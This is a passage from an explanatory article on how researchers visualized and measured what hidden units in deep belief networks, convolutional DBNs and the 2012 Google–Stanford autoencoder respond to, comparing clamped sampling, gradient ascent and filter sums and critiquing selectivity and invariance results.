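The average is correct only if the chain visits each kind of image in the right proportion. Suppose that with some unit on, the model assigns 70% of the probability to threes and 30% to eights. A chain that starts among the eights and never leaves would produce a clean average eight with no sign of the threes.

This happens in practice. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues explain in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) that a chain moves slowly between modes (regions of high probability) when wide regions of improbable images separate them. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a better model puts less probability on the blurry images in between. When they sampled from networks trained on MNIST, a chain in the first layer stayed on the same digit, while a chain in the second layer moved among the classes. The Montreal comparison of 2009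 used second-layer units, so the problem may have affected it less.

Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021), in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained an RBM on only the zeros and ones from MNIST. They checked the chain every 1,000 steps, and it stayed in the class where it had started. The two digits have very different hidden representations, so many hidden units would have to flip at once to get from one to the other. In a simple, exactly solvable model with two modes, the waiting time to switch modes grows exponentially with the number of visible units, and Gibbs sampling was no faster than flipping one visible unit at a time.

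An RBM trained on all ten digits does get from 0 to 1, because it can pass through the other digits. This helps the Montreal experiment, which used all ten. But clamping a unit could make some of those intermediate digits improbable and again prevent the RBM from getting from 0 to 1.

The number of steps also matters. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* says that 300 iterations from a random start were not quite enough for the 2006 network to always settle into images of the clamped label. Hinton and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations between the samples they printed. Erhan and colleagues took a sample every 100 iterations and did not say whether they discarded the early ones, though they acknowledged that the chain does not always mix well.

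Researchers are still working on the problem. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) describes a sampler that uses copies of the model saved during training. In *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026) propose a sampler that can cross between distant modes in a single transition.

### Why autoencoders are left out

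An autoencoder has no probability distribution over codes. A researcher could set one code unit to 1, but nothing in the model determines what values the other units should take. Deep belief networks have a similar limitation after fine-tuning with labels, because the adjusted weights no longer define a model to sample from, so Erhan and colleagues compared the methods on networks that had received only unsupervised training.

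They wrote that sampling could not be applied to autoencoders. Four years later, Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013) partly overturned this in another Montreal paper, *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*. They sampled from a denoising autoencoder by corrupting an image, drawing a new image from the distribution of reconstructions, and repeating. They proved that the samples approach the distribution of the training data, provided that the denoiser's estimates become accurate with enough data and that repeating these steps can lead from any image to any other.

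However, the chain moves from image to image, with no obvious place to clamp a hidden unit. A researcher could keep only the samples that activate the unit, but this would be much like searching the training set.

### When sampling and gradient ascent agree

Bayes' rule connects clamped sampling with activation maximization:

p(hᵢⱼ = 1 | x) = p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1) p(hᵢⱼ = 1) / p(x)

In a deep belief network, the probability that a unit is on rises with its total input, so activation maximization approximately maximizes the left side over x. Clamped sampling draws images from p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1), the first factor on the right.

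Suppose this distribution is concentrated entirely at one image, x⁺. Every sample is then x⁺, and so is the average. The right-hand side is zero for every other image, so x⁺ also maximizes the left-hand side, and the two methods agree. Erhan and colleagues argue that the methods should also give very similar results if the clamped distribution is only sufficiently concentrated around x⁺ compared with p(x).

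Taken literally, the assumption describes a unit that is on for only one image, but a sigmoid unit's probability of being on never reaches zero. The weaker condition often fails too. Since p(hᵢⱼ = 1) is the same for every image, activation maximization in effect maximizes the ratio p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1)/p(x), which can be high for an image that the model almost never generates.

For example, suppose a unit is on 10% of the time. One ordinary image of a three makes up 10% of all the images the model generates and 20% of those generated with the unit on. The probability that the unit is on for this three is 0.2 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.2. An image of a lone curved stroke makes up 0.01% of all images and 0.09% of those with the unit on, so its probability is 0.0009 × 0.1/0.0001 = 0.9. Clamped sampling would produce the three more than 200 times as often as the stroke, even though the stroke activates the unit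 far more.

The Montreal results look much like this. The samples and their averages resembled training examples, while the results of gradient ascent looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since the samples also reflect all the other units involved. They attributed the failure of the assumption to the network's nonlinearities, but in the example above, dividing by p(x) is enough to make the two methods give different results.

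The search can also leave the set of images where the argument applies. A model of binary pixels assigns no probability to an image with negative pixels, so Bayes' rule does not apply there, but the feedforward network still computes an activation that gradient ascent can increase.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, later put sampling and gradient ascent into one framework. To generate an image of class y, their program repeatedly makes the update

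x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃

The first term makes the image look more like a typical image, the second raises the classifier's confidence in the class, and the noise keeps the results varied. Activation maximization with no model of images corresponds to (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0). Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a search can produce "fooling" images, which a classifier confidently assigns to a class although people can't recognize anything in them.

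Fixing the norm, as the Montreal group did, prevents unlimited contrast but does little to make an image look like a digit. Clamped sampling takes p(x) into account, so its pictures are more recognizable, but they also show much that has nothing to do with the unit. Many later methods add a learned model of images to the search or replace the search with one. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a diffusion model.

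### Adding up the filters below

The third method needs no sampling and no search. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used it to display the second layer of a sparse deep belief network trained on patches of natural photographs. Let wₖ be the filter of first-layer unit k and vₖ the weight that connects this unit to the chosen second-layer unit. The picture of the second-layer unit is

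v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

with only the terms whose weights vₖ are largest in absolute value. Lee, Grosse and colleagues extended the method to a third layer in 2009 by treating the second-layer pictures as filters and adding those up in turn.

The number of terms to keep is a matter of judgment. After training, most of the second-layer weights in the sparse network were very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative, so a few filters could approximate the whole sum. In one figure, Lee and colleagues used three per unit. Erhan and colleagues used 100, a number they called subjective. Their networks were built from ordinary RBMs, which probably spread their weights more evenly. If a unit had 500 weights that followed a bell curve, the three largest would account for only 5 or 6% of the sum of all the squared weights, and the 100 largest for about 65%.

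Many small weights can matter if their filters are alike. Fifty nearly identical filters with weights of 0.1 together count for more than one filter with a weight of 1, but a researcher who kept only the few filters with the largest weights might show the one and drop most of the 50. Erhan and colleagues warned that such a picture could be misleading. They also objected that the method bypasses the nonlinearities between the layers.

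### The link to the gradient

The filter sum is nevertheless closely related to activation maximization. Write the second-layer unit's activation as h = v′σ(Wx), where the rows of W are the first-layer filters, v′ is the row of weights that connects them to the unit, and the biases are left out. By the chain rule,

∂h/∂x = v′ diag(σ′(Wx)) W

The middle factor is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the first-layer units' sigmoids. The gradient is therefore also a weighted sum of filters, in which filter k has the weight vₖσ′(wₖ·x) instead of vₖ. If all the slopes are equal, they change only the gradient's length, and it points along v′W, the complete filter sum.

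Erhan and colleagues' condition is that the first-layer units are not saturated, meaning they are not on the flat parts of the sigmoid. The directions are then roughly the same, but the slopes can differ quite a lot well before saturation. The slope peaks at 0.25 when a unit's input is 0. At an input of 1.5, the output is 0.82, which is hardly saturated, but the slope has already fallen to 0.15.

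The condition fits sparse networks poorly. Lee and colleagues set a target average activation of 0.02 for their first-layer units, and at that output the slope is less than a tenth of its maximum. For a typical image patch, most first-layer units would be on the flat part, and the gradient would depend mainly on the few that were not. So v′W is probably a bad estimate of the gradient in the network for which the Stanford group used the filter sum. The sum can still be a useful picture. When the group tested four second-layer units with pairs of lines, each responded most when the lines matched its strongest first-layer filters.

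The two-pixel unit from the account of gradient ascent, h = σ(2x₁) − σ(x₂), shows what the filter sum misses. The first-layer filters are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second-layer weights are 1 and −1. The filter sum is

1 × (2, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1)

or (0.89, −0.45) after rescaling to norm 1. The true optimum at that norm is near (0.78, −0.62), about 12° away.

The gap comes from the lower units' slopes at the optimum. The first unit receives an input of 2 × 0.78 = 1.56 and has a slope of 0.14, while the second receives −0.62 and has a slope of 0.23. Compared with an input of 0, raising x₁ further has over 40% less effect, and lowering x₂ has about 9% less. The filter sum weights both units as if their inputs were still 0, so it puts too much on the first pixel.

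In this case the error lowers h only slightly, from 0.48 at the optimum to 0.47 for the filter sum. The error grows with contrast. For very faint images the filter sum is exactly right, but at norm 5 the optimum has moved to about (2.7, −4.2). The filter sum's direction hasn't changed, so it is now 31° off and reaches h = 0.90 instead of 0.98.

Dropping filters does more damage at norm 1. The two weights are equally large, so there is no principled way to choose between them. If the researcher kept only the first filter, the picture would be (1, 0), without the second pixel, and h would be 0.38.

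### The Montreal comparison

Erhan and colleagues showed the three methods' results side by side for 36 second-layer units from their deep belief network trained on MNIST and 144 from the one trained on natural image patches.

With a unit clamped on, the MNIST network produced one or two kinds of digit, so the average looked like one digit or two digits on top of each other. On the natural patches, the samples for any one unit mostly showed the same pattern. The filter sums seemed to contain only parts of the features that gradient ascent found, and gradient ascent tended to give sharper patterns. The group considered the gradient ascent images more interesting but said it had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

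Individual samples are more informative than an average of two digits, because the model would rarely generate the overlay itself. Clamping a unit that detects a stroke shared by fours and nines could well produce both digits, while gradient ascent finds just the stroke. This is one way the samples could have two modes when the search finds a single peak.

The plain average is also less informative for a unit that is on for nearly every image, because E[x | hᵢⱼ = 1] is then almost the same as the average of everything the model generates. Subtracting the average image generated with the unit held at 0 would remove what the two averages have in common, but the group showed only the averages with the unit on.

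Erhan and colleagues saw sampling and gradient ascent as complementary. Gradient ascent gives a feature, leaving the researcher to work out which examples would fit it, whereas with sampling the researcher has to find the feature that the examples share.

### How much the agreement is worth

Erhan and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their report that "the results are consistent across various techniques", but later wrote more cautiously that many of the images share some features but "have a different nature". They gave no figure for how similar the images were, although they could have computed the correlation between any two of them. Comparing the activations would not have shown which method was best, because gradient ascent is designed to maximize activation and should score highest.

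The three methods were likely to agree somewhat because they all use the same trained weights, and each step of gradient ascent adds a filter sum with adjusted weights to the image. A match between gradient ascent and the filter sum mainly suggests that the slopes of the first-layer units don't differ too much. An untrained network with small random weights should produce the same match, so the match isn't evidence that the unit has learned anything.

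Agreement with clamped sampling is stronger evidence. The sampling chain starts from random hidden states, not the noisy grey image used to start every gradient search, and it also depends on the rest of the network. If both methods lead to the same pattern, a badly chosen step size or an unlucky starting image is less likely to explain it. On the 12 × 12 natural patches, the samples for a unit mostly showed one pattern, which gives some independent support to the single peaks the searches found.

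Both methods also failed on patches of 20 × 20 pixels. Gradient ascent no longer converged on one image, and the clamped samples had many modes and their average was no longer interpretable. The gradient search is therefore less likely to be the only cause.

But none of the three methods tests the unit on real images. All three can produce the same pseudo-digit even if the unit responds just as strongly to many other patterns in actual handwriting. To find out, a researcher has to present real or controlled images and record the responses.

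## Measured selectivity in Stanford's sparse and convolutional deep belief networks

Honglak Lee, Andrew Ng and others at Stanford were recording how higher units respond to controlled images in 2007, two years before the Montreal report. They first compared second-layer units in a sparse deep belief network with cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. In 2009 they measured how well individual features in a convolutional deep belief network separated faces, motorbikes and cars.

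### The sparse network and monkey area V2

Nothing in an ordinary RBM makes a hidden unit stay off most of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective in 2007. With m training images v⁽¹⁾ to v⁽ᵐ⁾ and a target activation p, the program minimizes

−Σₗ log P(v⁽ˡ⁾) + λ Σⱼ (p − (1/m) Σₗ E[hⱼ | v⁽ˡ⁾])²

The first term is small when the model gives the training images a high probability. The second term grows as any hidden unit's average activation moves away from p, and λ sets its weight.

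Each training step applies contrastive divergence and then a correction for the penalty, which changes only the biases. A single batch of 200 patches gives a biased estimate of the penalty's gradient, so the group restricted the correction to the parameter that most directly controls how often a unit turns on. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations* (2010), gives a simpler rule that worked about as well, which changes each bias in proportion to the target p minus the unit's average activation. If the target is 0.02 and a unit averages 0.10, its bias keeps falling until only the patches that best fit its weights turn it on.

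The group trained a network with 400 first-layer and 200 second-layer units on 100,000 patches of 14 × 14 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. The first-layer filters were edges. Some second-layer units combined edges along the same line into longer contours, and others combined edges that met at an angle into corners and junctions.

The comparison with the brain concerned V2, the second area of the visual cortex. V2 receives input from V1, where many cells respond to edges at a particular angle, but physiologists knew much less about what V2 cells respond to. Ito and Komatsu had tested V2 cells in macaques with pairs of lines that met at a point, varying the direction of each line separately. About 80% of the cells responded to specific angles. A cell's response to an angle depended heavily on its response to each line alone, and was often additive. But 29 cells had such narrow preferences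 that adding up their responses to single lines could not easily explain them.

Lee and colleagues showed their network the same kind of angles. For each second-layer unit, they moved the angles all over the patch to find the position with the strongest response, then presented the whole set there. They left out the roughly 5% of units that responded most to random blurry patterns.

In the sparse network, 17% of the units had a preferred angle between 60° and 120°, compared with 22% of the monkey cells. In a deep belief network built from ordinary RBMs, only 2% did. In a layer of 200 units, that is about 4 units, compared with roughly 30 in the sparse network. With long training and the right settings, ordinary RBMs did sometimes learn edges in the first layer, but the second layer still contained few corners, so a lack of first-layer edges can't explain the gap.

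The match with the monkeys' 22% is less impressive than it may seem. If preferred angles were spread evenly between 0° and 180°, a third of them would fall in this range, so near-right angles are not especially common in either the monkeys or the network. The group also compared how well units tolerated changes to each line, to the width of the angle and to its orientation. They judged the match fairly good along many of these dimensions, but compared histograms by eye and did not report a statistical test. In a second experiment, more units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones and few preferred three-armed stars, which agrees with another study of monkey V2.

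Lee and colleagues acknowledged that even a close match would not show that V2 works like a deep belief network, and suggested that contours and corners may simply be basic to the statistics of natural images. Later work by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) supports this. In *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model*, they replaced both RBMs with a variant of K-means, a simple clustering algorithm. For each patch, the variant turns on the few units whose stored patterns are closest, then moves each of those patterns toward the average of the patches that activated its unit. Two such layers also produced corners, with angle statistics similar to those of the sparse network and the monkeys.

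Hu and colleagues also found that whether the sparse deep belief network learns corners depends on how sparse its second layer is. With a second-layer sparsity target of 0.02, the filters looked much like the first-layer edges. Corners and junctions appeared at 0.03 and 0.04. Lee and colleagues had used 0.05, so their result depends partly on a setting that nobody had derived from the brain. Still, the 2007 study is better evidence about single units than filter pictures are, because it measured what the units responded to and compared the results with those from an ordinary RBM.

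### One filter for every position

A patch of 14 × 14 pixels can hold a corner but is too small for a face. In a 200 × 200 image, which has 40,000 pixels, an ordinary RBM would have to learn the same edge separately at each position. In 2009, Lee and colleagues introduced the convolutional deep belief network to avoid this repetition.

Its hidden units form groups. All units in a group share one filter, and each applies it to a different position in the image. The unit at position (i, j) in group k receives the input

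Iᵏᵢⱼ = bₖ + Σᵣₛ Wᵏᵣₛ vᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁,ⱼ₊ₛ₋₁

where Wᵏ is the group's filter and bₖ its bias. A filter of 10 × 10 pixels fits into a 200 × 200 image at 191 × 191 = 36,481 positions, so a group has that many units. With 24 groups, the layer has about 876,000 units but only 2,400 filter weights. An ordinary RBM with as many hidden units would need about 35 billion.

Weight sharing makes inspection easier, because one picture of a filter describes a whole group of units. It also prevents the network from learning to treat the top of an image differently from the bottom, at least in the first layer.

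### Probabilistic max-pooling

To detect anything larger than an edge, the next layer has to cover a larger area of the image. Convolutional networks trained with labels commonly did this with max-pooling, which divides a layer into small blocks and passes on only the strongest response in each. But max-pooling runs only upward from the image, and a generative model also has to run downward.

Lee and colleagues designed a version that works in both directions. Each block of C × C units (the detection units) connects to one pooling unit. At most one detection unit in the block may be on, and the pooling unit is on exactly when one of them is. A 2 × 2 block therefore has only five possible states: one of the four units is on, or all of them are off. If unit a receives the input Iₐ, the probabilities are

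P(unit a on) = exp(Iₐ) / (1 + Σ_b exp(I_b))

P(pooling unit off) = 1 / (1 + Σ_b exp(I_b))

where the sums run over all the units in the block, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the state in which everything is off.

Suppose the four inputs are 1, 0, −1 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 0.37 and 1, and adding the extra 1 gives a denominator of 6.09.

| State of the block | Weight | Probability |
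|---|---|---|
| First unit on (input 1) | 2.72 | 0.45 |
| Second unit on (input 0) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Third unit on (input −1) | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Fourth unit on (input 0) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| All off, pooling unit off | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The pooling unit is thus on with probability 0.84. In an ordinary RBM, the first unit would be on with probability σ(1) = 0.73, regardless of its neighbors' states. Here it competes with them, which lowers the probability to 0.45.

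If a slight shift in the image only rearranges the inputs within the block, the pooling unit's probability stays at 0.84. It changes only when a strong input enters or leaves the block. The network's design therefore makes it tolerant of small shifts even before training.

The pooling unit also receives a signal from the layer above, which the model adds to the input of every detection unit in the block. This makes it more likely that one of them is on but doesn't change their relative chances. All connections in the network run both ways, unlike those in the 2006 deep belief network. In *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, a revised account of the work, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) therefore describe the model as closely related to the deep Boltzmann machine.

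To record a unit's response to an image, the group usually passed probabilities up and down the network about five times instead of making one upward pass. A second-layer response could therefore depend on the third layer, although the 2011 paper reports that a single upward pass gave similar results in most cases.

### From edges to parts to objects

The group first trained a two-layer network on photographs of natural scenes. The 24 filters in the first layer learned to detect edges, and many of the 100 in the second responded to contours, corners, angles and the boundaries of surfaces. These features are much like those in the 2007 network, but this network handled full-sized images.

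Lee and colleagues tested the features on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories. They trained a support vector machine on the activations of the pooling units, using 15 or 30 labeled images per category. Accuracy was 57.7% with 15 images and 65.4% with 30. The first layer alone gave 53.2% and 60.5%, so the second layer added 4 to 5 percentage points. The best comparable method used hand-designed features and reached 59.0% and 66.2%. Systems that combined many kinds of features did considerably better, reaching up to 77.7% with 30 images, according to the 2011 paper.

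This was a strong result for features learned from scenery unrelated to the test. But it isn't evidence of object detectors, because a classifier can do well by combining thousands of responses to corners and contours, even if none is specific to a category.

To get features for whole objects, the group kept the first layer from the natural scenes and trained new second and third layers on at most 100 photographs from a single Caltech-101 category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The second layer had 40 filters and the third had 24. They drew each filter as the weighted sum of the filters in the layer below, the method that Erhan and colleagues compared with gradient ascent. In these pictures, the second-layer filters look like parts of the object and the third-layer filters look like larger arrangements of parts, often most of a face or a car.

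The increase in size follows partly from the architecture. Given the sizes of the filters and pooling blocks, a first-layer unit covers 10 × 10 pixels, a second-layer unit 39 × 39 and a third-layer unit 120 × 120. In the classification test, the group scaled photographs to 150 pixels along the longer side, so a third-layer unit could take in most of the picture, while a second-layer unit could detect only a part. The architecture doesn't explain why the filters came to look like faces, but the order of edges, parts and objects was already determined once the group had chosen the layer sizes and the training images.

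### How specific the features were

Filter pictures leave out the nonlinearities between layers, so the group also measured the features' responses. They took three networks, one trained on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, and tested how well each feature picked out its network's category from photographs of all three.

Their measure was the area under the precision–recall curve. Sort the test images by how strongly a feature responds, and draw a cutoff somewhere in the list. Precision is the proportion of images above the cutoff that belong to the category, and recall is the proportion of the category's images that lie above it. Moving the cutoff from top to bottom traces the curve. The area is 1 if every face comes before every other image. If the three categories were equally common in the test, a feature with random responses would score about 0.33. The averages (± standard deviation)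 were:

| Network trained on | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 ± 0.17 | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Cars | 0.43 ± 0.19 | 0.72 ± 0.23 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |

These scores are averages over the features in a layer, so a lucky choice of feature can't explain them. A "feature" here is not quite a single unit, because the program divided the image into regions and took a high quantile of each filter's activations in each region. Lee and colleagues chose the number of regions and the quantile that gave the most information about the category labels. This choice probably raised the scores a little, and the group does not report whether it used separate images to make it.

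In the table, features seem to become more specific with depth, but the large increase from the first layer to the second also coincides with a change in training images. The first layer was trained on natural scenes, and the second on photographs of the category in question. The group did not report results for a second layer trained on natural scenes, which would have shown how much of the increase from 0.39 to 0.86 comes from depth alone. The second and third layers were trained on the same images, and the gain between them is smaller: 0.09 for faces, 0.12 for motorbikes and 0.15 for cars.

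### The images came presorted

A more serious problem is that every photograph used to train the upper two layers of the face network showed a face. People had already grouped these images, so the network did not have to learn to separate faces from other objects. The 24 third-layer filters had only faces to model, so it isn't surprising that nearly all of them responded more to faces than to motorbikes. The standard deviation of only 0.03 fits this explanation.

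Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) made this objection in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which describes the Google–Stanford network, a sparse autoencoder rather than a deep belief network. They called the face detector interesting but wrote that it needed "a certain degree of supervision during dataset construction", because the training images were aligned, homogeneous and from one selected category. They trained their own network on unsorted frames from YouTube videos. Ng co-wrote both papers, so the criticism came partly from the group that had done the original work.

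Lee and colleagues explained in a footnote to the 2009 paper that by "unlabeled" they meant nobody had specified where the object was in the image. The main text still described the setting as unsupervised. They made the corresponding sentence more accurate in the 2011 version, claiming only that the algorithm could learn the parts without knowing the positions of the objects and their parts.

The results for elephants and chairs partly answer the complaint about alignment, since both vary considerably in shape and viewpoint and the network still learned parts for them. Lee also trained second layers on seven categories from MSRC-21, a dataset whose images differ much more in scale, position and appearance. The filters still looked specific to their categories, and adding them to an existing pixel-labeling program raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 78.0%. But each of these layers, too, was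 trained on only one category.

Another experiment in the 2009 paper addresses the complaint about sorting. The group trained the second and third layers on a random mixture of unlabeled images of faces, cars, motorbikes and airplanes. The second layer learned some parts specific to one category and some shared by several, while the third layer became more specific.

Since nobody had decided in advance which category a feature should detect, the group measured conditional entropy this time. They took the images for which a feature was strongly active, above 0.95, and calculated how uncertain the category remained:

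H = −Σ_c P(c | active) log₂ P(c | active)

With four equally common categories, a feature that is equally likely to be active for each has an entropy of 2 bits. If it is active equally often for cars and motorbikes but never for the others, the entropy is 1 bit. If 90% of the images that strongly activate it are faces and the rest are spread evenly over the other categories, the entropy is about 0.63 bits, and if only faces activate it, the entropy is 0. The entropies fell from layer to layer, though the group published only a histogram, without averages.

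This experiment answers part of the objection. No label or folder separated the four categories during training, yet individual third-layer features came to respond more strongly to one of them. The network can therefore separate a small number of categories on its own.

But the network only had to separate four categories, which people had picked and which look very different from one another. Every photograph came from a collection that people had assembled to show one object each. Ordinary photographs contain many kinds of object, often several at once and most of them rare, and there is much less to gain from a feature that models faces if faces take up a small fraction of the data. The entropy measure also ignores how many images of a category a feature misses. A feature that is strongly active for three faces and nothing else gets a perfect score, and so does any feature that passes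 the threshold for just one image. If strong activations are rarer in the third layer, this could explain some of the drop in entropy, but the group did not report how many images passed the threshold.

### Filling in half a face

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers could influence the lower ones. They set the left half of each held-out face photograph to zero, ran 20 rounds of Gibbs sampling over all the hidden layers, and projected the second layer's activations back into an image. For comparison, they also projected that layer's activations after a single upward pass.

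After the upward pass, the second layer responded little to the blank half, which contained nothing to detect. Sampling then produced second-layer activity for the missing parts of the face, because the visible half had activated third-layer units that sent signals back down.

The pooling formula shows how this can happen. If every unit in a blank 2 × 2 block receives an input of −3, the pooling unit is on with probability 4e⁻³/(1 + 4e⁻³) = 0.17. If the layer above adds a signal of 2, each input rises to −1 and the probability rises to 0.60. This resembles clamped sampling, except that the visible half of the photograph, rather than the researcher, turns on the higher units.

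The upward-pass control rules out the possibility that the second layer filled in the face without help from above. But the results are selected examples without a score, and the 2011 paper calls them a proof of concept that may not compete with specialized programs for completing faces. They are also weak evidence that the third layer had recognized a face in particular. A network whose upper layers model only faces would have little else to fill in, and the group did not show what happens when the input is half a car.

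### Testing invariance directly

A useful object detector should also keep responding when the object moves or turns. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), including Lee and Ng, designed a score for this. Their test starts from transformations that matter for recognizing objects, whereas Berkes and Wiskott had looked for the changes a unit tolerates best.

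The score is a ratio of two firing rates. A unit "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold, which the program sets separately for each unit so that it fires for 1% of random images. This is the global firing rate, G = 0.01. The program then takes the images that activate the unit most, transforms them slightly and records the proportion L for which the unit still fires. The score is

S = L/G

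A unit that fires for 30% of the transformed images scores 0.30/0.01 = 30, and one that fires for all of them scores 100. A unit that is on for every possible image has L = G = 1 and scores only 1, so being insensitive to everything doesn't count as invariance.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to artificial gratings, changing their phase or orientation, and to videos of natural scenes. In the videos, which ran at 60 frames per second, they compared a patch with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. Separate videos showed sideways movement, camera rotation and objects turning in depth. All the networks had learned from still photographs taken elsewhere.

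Depth only slightly improved the scores of ordinary stacked autoencoders, which are trained on uncorrupted inputs. The group trained 73 networks with one to three layers and different settings, then retrained the best network of each depth 100 times from new random weights. The average score rose with depth, with a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰, which is so small mostly because they trained so many copies. Deeper networks were slightly less invariant to movement, but their invariance to both kinds of rotation increased by more. Sparsity and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) affected the score more than depth did. Among single-layer networks, the score was 25.88 without either and 32.41 with the best combination.

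The convolutional deep belief network improved much more from its first layer to its second:

| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grating phase | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Movement in natural video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in natural video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

A score of 95.3 for phase means the units kept firing for about 95% of the shifted gratings. Rotation in depth had the largest relative gain, at 80%.

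Goodfellow and colleagues warned against comparing these numbers directly with those for the autoencoders, because the units cover areas of different sizes. The autoencoders received patches of 14 × 14 pixels at every depth. In the convolutional network, a pooling unit covers 11 × 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 × 31 in the second. This also complicates the comparison between the network's two layers, since a three-pixel shift is a much smaller disturbance to a unit that covers an area 31 pixels wide than to one that covers an area 11 pixels wide.

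Much of the gain also came from the architecture. The group said it was unsurprising that a network with shared filters and pooling tolerates movement. Its tolerance of rotation in depth is more interesting because nobody had designed the network to handle it. But an object turns only slightly in a twelfth of a second, and within a small patch this can look much like a sideways shift, which pooling absorbs. The study did not include an untrained convolutional network, which would have shown how much the architecture contributes by itself. It is therefore stronger evidence that stacking pooled layers increases invariance than that the network learned to be invariant.

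At the end of the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues report that they calculated how much information individual units carried about the Caltech-101 categories. None of the networks, including the convolutional one, gave good results. They had all learned only from natural scenes, and the group suspected that current algorithms could not yet learn units highly selective for specific categories from natural images alone.

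This provides the comparison missing from the table of selectivity scores, although the group used a different measure and gave no numbers. It suggests that the high scores for faces, motorbikes and cars depended mainly on training the upper layers with photographs of those objects. Lee's 2010 thesis listed learning features for all object categories from millions of unlabeled images as an unsolved problem. The convolutional network took too much computation to train beyond several hundred filters per layer, and it worked less well for objects that change shape.

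## The 2012 Google–Stanford network and its face and cat neurons

Lee and colleagues' face features came from networks whose upper layers were trained only on photographs of faces. Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Andrew Ng and five others at Google and Stanford tested whether a face detector could also emerge from images that nobody had labeled or sorted, and presented their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2012. One neuron in their network distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, and other neurons detected cat faces and human bodies somewhat less accurately.

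The group had a practical reason for asking, since labeled images are expensive and unlabeled ones are nearly free. The question also mattered scientifically, because if a network could learn a face neuron from unlabeled images, a baby might, in principle, learn to group faces just by seeing many of them, without supervision or rewards. Le and colleagues linked this idea to the grandmother neuron.

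The Google–Stanford group suspected that earlier networks had learned little beyond edges and blobs partly because researchers had used small images, datasets and models to keep training times reasonable. The group therefore kept familiar techniques but made the images, dataset and model much larger. The Google engineer Jeff Dean recalled in a talk, *Stanford AI Club* (2025), that the project began when he ran into Ng in an office kitchen. Ng mentioned that his students were getting good results with neural networks, and Dean suggested training really big ones.

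### Ten million video frames

The training set contained one 200 × 200 pixel color frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The group whitened the frames before training. Using a single frame per video avoided near-duplicates and meant that the network received no information about movement.

X, Google's experimental lab, writes on its website that the team fed the network thumbnails of cats, but the paper describes random frames from random videos. The difference matters because a collection of cat pictures would have been presorted in the way Le and colleagues had criticized in the earlier face network.

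To estimate how common faces were, the group cut 100,000 random patches of 60 × 60 pixels from the frames and ran a standard face detector on them. It found faces in fewer than 3%. The share of whole frames containing a face is probably higher, since each patch covers only 9% of a frame. Since 3% of 10 million is 300,000, even a neuron that always takes input from the same part of the frame could have been exposed to a great many faces during training.

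The videos were a skewed sample of the visual world. Le and colleagues observed that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the frames, so after finding a neuron for faces, they looked for body and cat neurons.

### How the model differs from a deep belief network

The 2012 network is a sparse autoencoder. It assigns no probabilities to images or hidden states, so clamped sampling can't show what the cat neuron responds to. One upward pass computes all the network's activations. Le and colleagues also trained all its layers together, not one at a time as with the 2009 deep belief nets.

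People have often confused the 2012 network with the 2009 deep belief network, perhaps partly because the work came from overlapping groups. The slides for Le's conference talk open with the 2009 network's hierarchy of edges, face parts and faces before introducing the new model. Ranzato, however, lists the deep belief net and the deep sparse or denoising autoencoder separately in a chart that Fergus reproduces in *Introduction to Convolutional Networks*.

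The group also had a technical reason not to reuse the convolutional deep belief network. It wanted neighboring units to have different weights, but according to *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, by Le, Ngiam and colleagues, the training method for that model breaks down unless neighboring units share weights.

### Filtering, pooling and normalizing

The network consists of three stages, each with the same three sublayers, which makes nine layers in all.

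The first sublayer applies filters. Each unit receives input from a window of 18 × 18 positions and outputs the weighted sum, with no sigmoid. In the first stage the window covers all three color channels, so a unit has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 weights. The units form eight maps, each covering the whole image. A filter unit in the second or third stage connects to all eight maps of the stage below, so it has 18 × 18 × 8 = 2,592 weights.

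Unlike in a convolutional network, every unit has its own filter. This matters for the second sublayer, which combines the outputs h of a 5 × 5 neighborhood of filter units in the same map:

p = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₂₅²)

This is L2 pooling, which Le's talk *Tera-scale deep learning* (2012) illustrates with two filters that detect the same edge at two places. The pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1 if the edge is at the first place and √(0² + 1²) = 1 if it is at the second. Squaring also removes the sign, so a filter contributes equally whether an edge runs from dark to light or from light to dark.

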